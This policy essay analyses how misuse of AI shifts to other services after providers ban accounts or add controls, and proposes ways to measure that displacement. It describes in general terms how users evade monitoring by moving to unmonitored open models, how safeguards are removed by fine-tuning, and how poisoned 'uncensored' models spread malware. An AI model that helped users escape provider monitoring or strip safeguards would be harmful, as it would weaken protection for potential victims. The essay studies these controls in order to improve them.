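In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an earlier argument that warnings of disaster from strong open models were a falsifiable prediction, and that there was little public evidence for it more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, which people called Black October, followed. Lambert still largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence of harm, because defenders also use AI tools to find and report flaws.

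### Predictions by offender and asset

The entries below are judgements. The last column gives arbitrary thresholds, chosen before the data arrive, for deciding whether each prediction was wrong.

| Offender and asset | Nearest case | Expected effect of controls | Likely route of displacement | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misuser, chatbot or API | Adverts warning about booters | Filters and bans stop most of them | Other chatbots, "uncensored" apps | Over half are misusing another service within three months |
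| Professional fraudster, fine-tuning service | Chip cards and online fraud | Screening of training data moves nearly all of them | Modified open-weight models | The fraud they commit falls by more than half |
| Reseller, stolen API access | Cloned phones | Default spending limits and quick cancellation at most providers cut losses for good | False accounts, free credits | Losses have not fallen a year after most providers act |
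| Rival company, a model's answers | Copied cards used abroad | Checks at one provider move requests, and checks at all of them slow the company | Resellers, other closed models, open models | Its requests to all providers fall by over half after checks at one |
| State service, closed weights | None close | Fewer successful thefts, about as many attempts | Insiders, suppliers, less guarded developers | Attempts on all developers fall after one improves its security |

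The prediction that blocked casual misusers will tend to give up is the most hopeful and among the easiest to test. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives everyday parallels. Commuters who can no longer speed on their usual road are unlikely to take a less convenient one, and underage drinkers may not know which other shops would serve them. The main reason to doubt the prediction is that other chatbots are much easier to find than a shop that sells alcohol to minors. To test it, researchers would have to follow the people who were blocked, because total misuse may rise anyway as better tools attract newcomers.

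Resellers should be easier to control than you would expect from how many there are, because every request made with a stolen key reaches the provider, just as every cloned phone had to connect through a phone company's network. Seizing a reseller's website should do much less than controls at the provider, probably reducing misuse for a few weeks, as booter takedowns did. But AI providers, unlike the phone companies, often leave the victim to pay for the stolen usage, so they may be slower to make spending limits the default.

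The predicted displacement may have begun among rival companies. Constantin reported that Moonshot had turned to models from Google and Meta for distillation, though the delays that Reuters' sources described suggest that switching had drawbacks.

A good substitute for stolen weights reduces theft as well as giving offenders somewhere else to go. A state gains little by stealing a released model if it can download one that is three months behind. An employee who wants to leak weights for attention has no such alternative, because he probably has access to only one developer's files. The two-person rule should therefore displace few of the lone leakers it stops to other targets.

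The prediction about states is almost impossible for outsiders to test, because intelligence agencies do not publish their failed attempts. Developers could compare the number of attempts they detect over time, but a fall might only mean that attackers had become better at hiding.

### When displacement makes things worse

A ban could cause malign displacement by pushing a user from a monitored service to an unmonitored model. The provider would no longer have a record of his requests and could no longer block them, warn anyone or cut him off.

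Two numbers determine whether the ban does more harm than good. Let m be the share of the original harm that came from users who move instead of stopping, and h the harm that movers do afterwards as a multiple of what they did before. If the users who stop do no further harm, the ban makes matters worse when:

m × h > 1

If banned users moved at the 43 percent rate that Bennett and Wright's burglars reported, and all had been equally harmful, those who moved would have to do more than 2.3 times as much harm as before to offset the harm prevented when the others gave up. If instead a tenth of the users had done nine-tenths of the harm, and all of these heavy users moved while the rest gave up, m would be 0.9 and an increase of just over 11 percent would be enough. Counting the people who give up can therefore be misleading, because most users can give up while the harm hardly falls.

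The difficulty of switching should keep h down, at least for a time. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At two bytes each, they would fill the memory of 30 AI chips with 200 gigabytes each. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors for this reason. Someone with one good graphics card must use a smaller model, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on one card match the frontier within a year. The delay for that person is therefore longer than Raschka's 64 days.

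An offender can avoid buying hardware by paying a company to run an open model. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack on a company network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices will not deter many criminals. But a hosting company receives every request and could choose to act as a guardian, so a move to a hosted open model is less worrying than a move to a private machine.

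Unmonitored models also carry risks for their users. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five "uncensored" models rigged to infect users' computers or make their coding assistants download malware. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November. Such traps may make offenders distrust unfamiliar models, as the police's fake booters made them distrust booter services, though here criminals set the traps and some of the victims are harmless hobbyists.

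Many offenders may not have moved away from monitored AI products. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos had collected from the computers of offenders who were still using monitored services such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The logs cannot show what share of criminals still use such services, because the analysis concerned cloud services and would miss anyone who had left them.

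Skilled offenders who do leave may come back better prepared. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. For a few heavy users, a provider might do better to restrict the answers, keep watching and inform the police before closing the account, much as the Dutch police watched the drug market Hansa before shutting it down. Keeping the account open is hard to justify if the model is still giving the user real help.

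### The objection from rare catastrophes

Someone worried about a biological attack might think average reductions in misuse are irrelevant. Suppose 1,000 people tried to use a model for one and only five had the skill and persistence to succeed. A control that stopped the other 995 would cut misuse by 99.5 percent without making an attack any less likely.

This is a good objection to measuring success by averages. The most determined people are also the most likely to switch to a substitute, which in biology may be nearly as capable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports OpenAI's August 2025 finding that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Current open models may also have weak safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught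 the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and sensitive biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI.

The objection is weaker as an argument against having controls. A model that explains each step could give some of the 995 a chance of succeeding, and safeguards on the strongest models prevent this until open models catch up. An attacker also needs materials and equipment, and controls on these apply whichever model he uses, unlike a filter at one AI company.

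An open-weight developer can add protection only before it publishes the weights. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Fasano and colleagues' tests are right, the delay achieved little. Controls on closed models are worth having because they delay catastrophic misuse, but they cannot be the main protection against it once open models are equally capable.

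### The objection from legitimate users

Most customers have done nothing wrong, and controls slow them down, reduce their privacy or restrict their access. Suppose one account in 1,000 is misused, and a filter catches 99 percent of misusers but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The filter would flag 990 misusers and 9,990 innocent customers among a million accounts, so about ten in every eleven flagged customers would be innocent. Real rates are not public, but filtering for any rare offence has this problem unless the filter is extremely accurate.

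Legitimate users can move to other models too. A security researcher whose questions a closed model keeps refusing may install an open one, and the provider then loses a customer without preventing any crime. *when guardrails go wrong*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, argues that open models make defence against hackers easier, using an accidental attack on Hugging Face as its example. AISI also lists private hosting and some kinds of safety research among the benefits of open weights, so preventing their release would mean losing those benefits.

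*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) questions how much restricting open weights would achieve. It points out that researchers removed safeguards by fine-tuning both an open model, Llama-2, and a closed one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so people could still remove them through a fine-tuning service. The two routes are not equal, though, because the provider of that service keeps control of the altered model.

The strength of the objection depends on the control. Spending limits and quick cancellation of stolen keys mostly protect customers, who have reason to welcome them. Identity checks are a moderate burden for most people but a serious one for those without the right documents. Regional blocks shut out everyone in a country, most of whom would have done no harm, while the large developers they were meant to stop got around them through resellers. On the evidence so far, these blocks have the worst balance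 of burden and benefit. Checks that apply only to the most dangerous abilities, such as OpenAI's vetted access for security professionals, impose less on everyone else and protect the abilities for which open models are weaker substitutes.

### Data for measuring displacement after account bans

Several providers together could compute the weighted displacement quotient for a wave of bans. A would be misuse at the provider that imposed the bans, B misuse at the other providers and hosting companies, and C a similar kind of misuse that the bans did not affect. Suppose the number of people using A for fraud fell from 1,000 to 400, the number at B rose from 500 to 740, and C stayed at 2,000:

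- Top: 740/2,000 − 500/2,000 = 0.12
- Bottom: 400/2,000 − 1,000/2,000 = −0.30
- Quotient: 0.12 / −0.30 = −0.40

Two-fifths of the gain would have moved, and 360 fewer people would be using these services for fraud.

The providers would need weekly counts for at least several months before and after the bans, all using the same definition of fraud. They would have to count people rather than accounts, because a banned customer who returned to A under another name would otherwise look like one who had stopped. They could match customers without exchanging names by comparing scrambled phone numbers or payment details, though a careful offender would change both. A measure of harm, such as the number of victims contacted, would show whether the heavy users were the ones who moved.

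Better detection could be mistaken for displacement. If A warns the other providers about a group and they start looking for it, B's count will rise even if nobody has moved. To avoid this, each provider would have to apply the same detection method to its old and new records.

The providers could get stronger evidence by randomizing when they ban accounts. If A chose at random which low-risk accounts to ban now and which to ban a month later, the second group would show what the first would have done that month without a ban. Delaying action against dangerous accounts would be wrong, so the result would mainly describe minor offenders, who are the least likely to move.

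None of these counts would include people using open models on private machines. If another 300 of the banned people had moved to such models, the quotient would be −0.90 instead of −0.40, and the true fall would be 60 people instead of 360. Download counts are too crude to measure this movement. Logs from offenders' own computers, like those Biasini analysed, could help if investigators collected them from the same kinds of offender before and after the bans and recorded the use of local models as well as cloud services.
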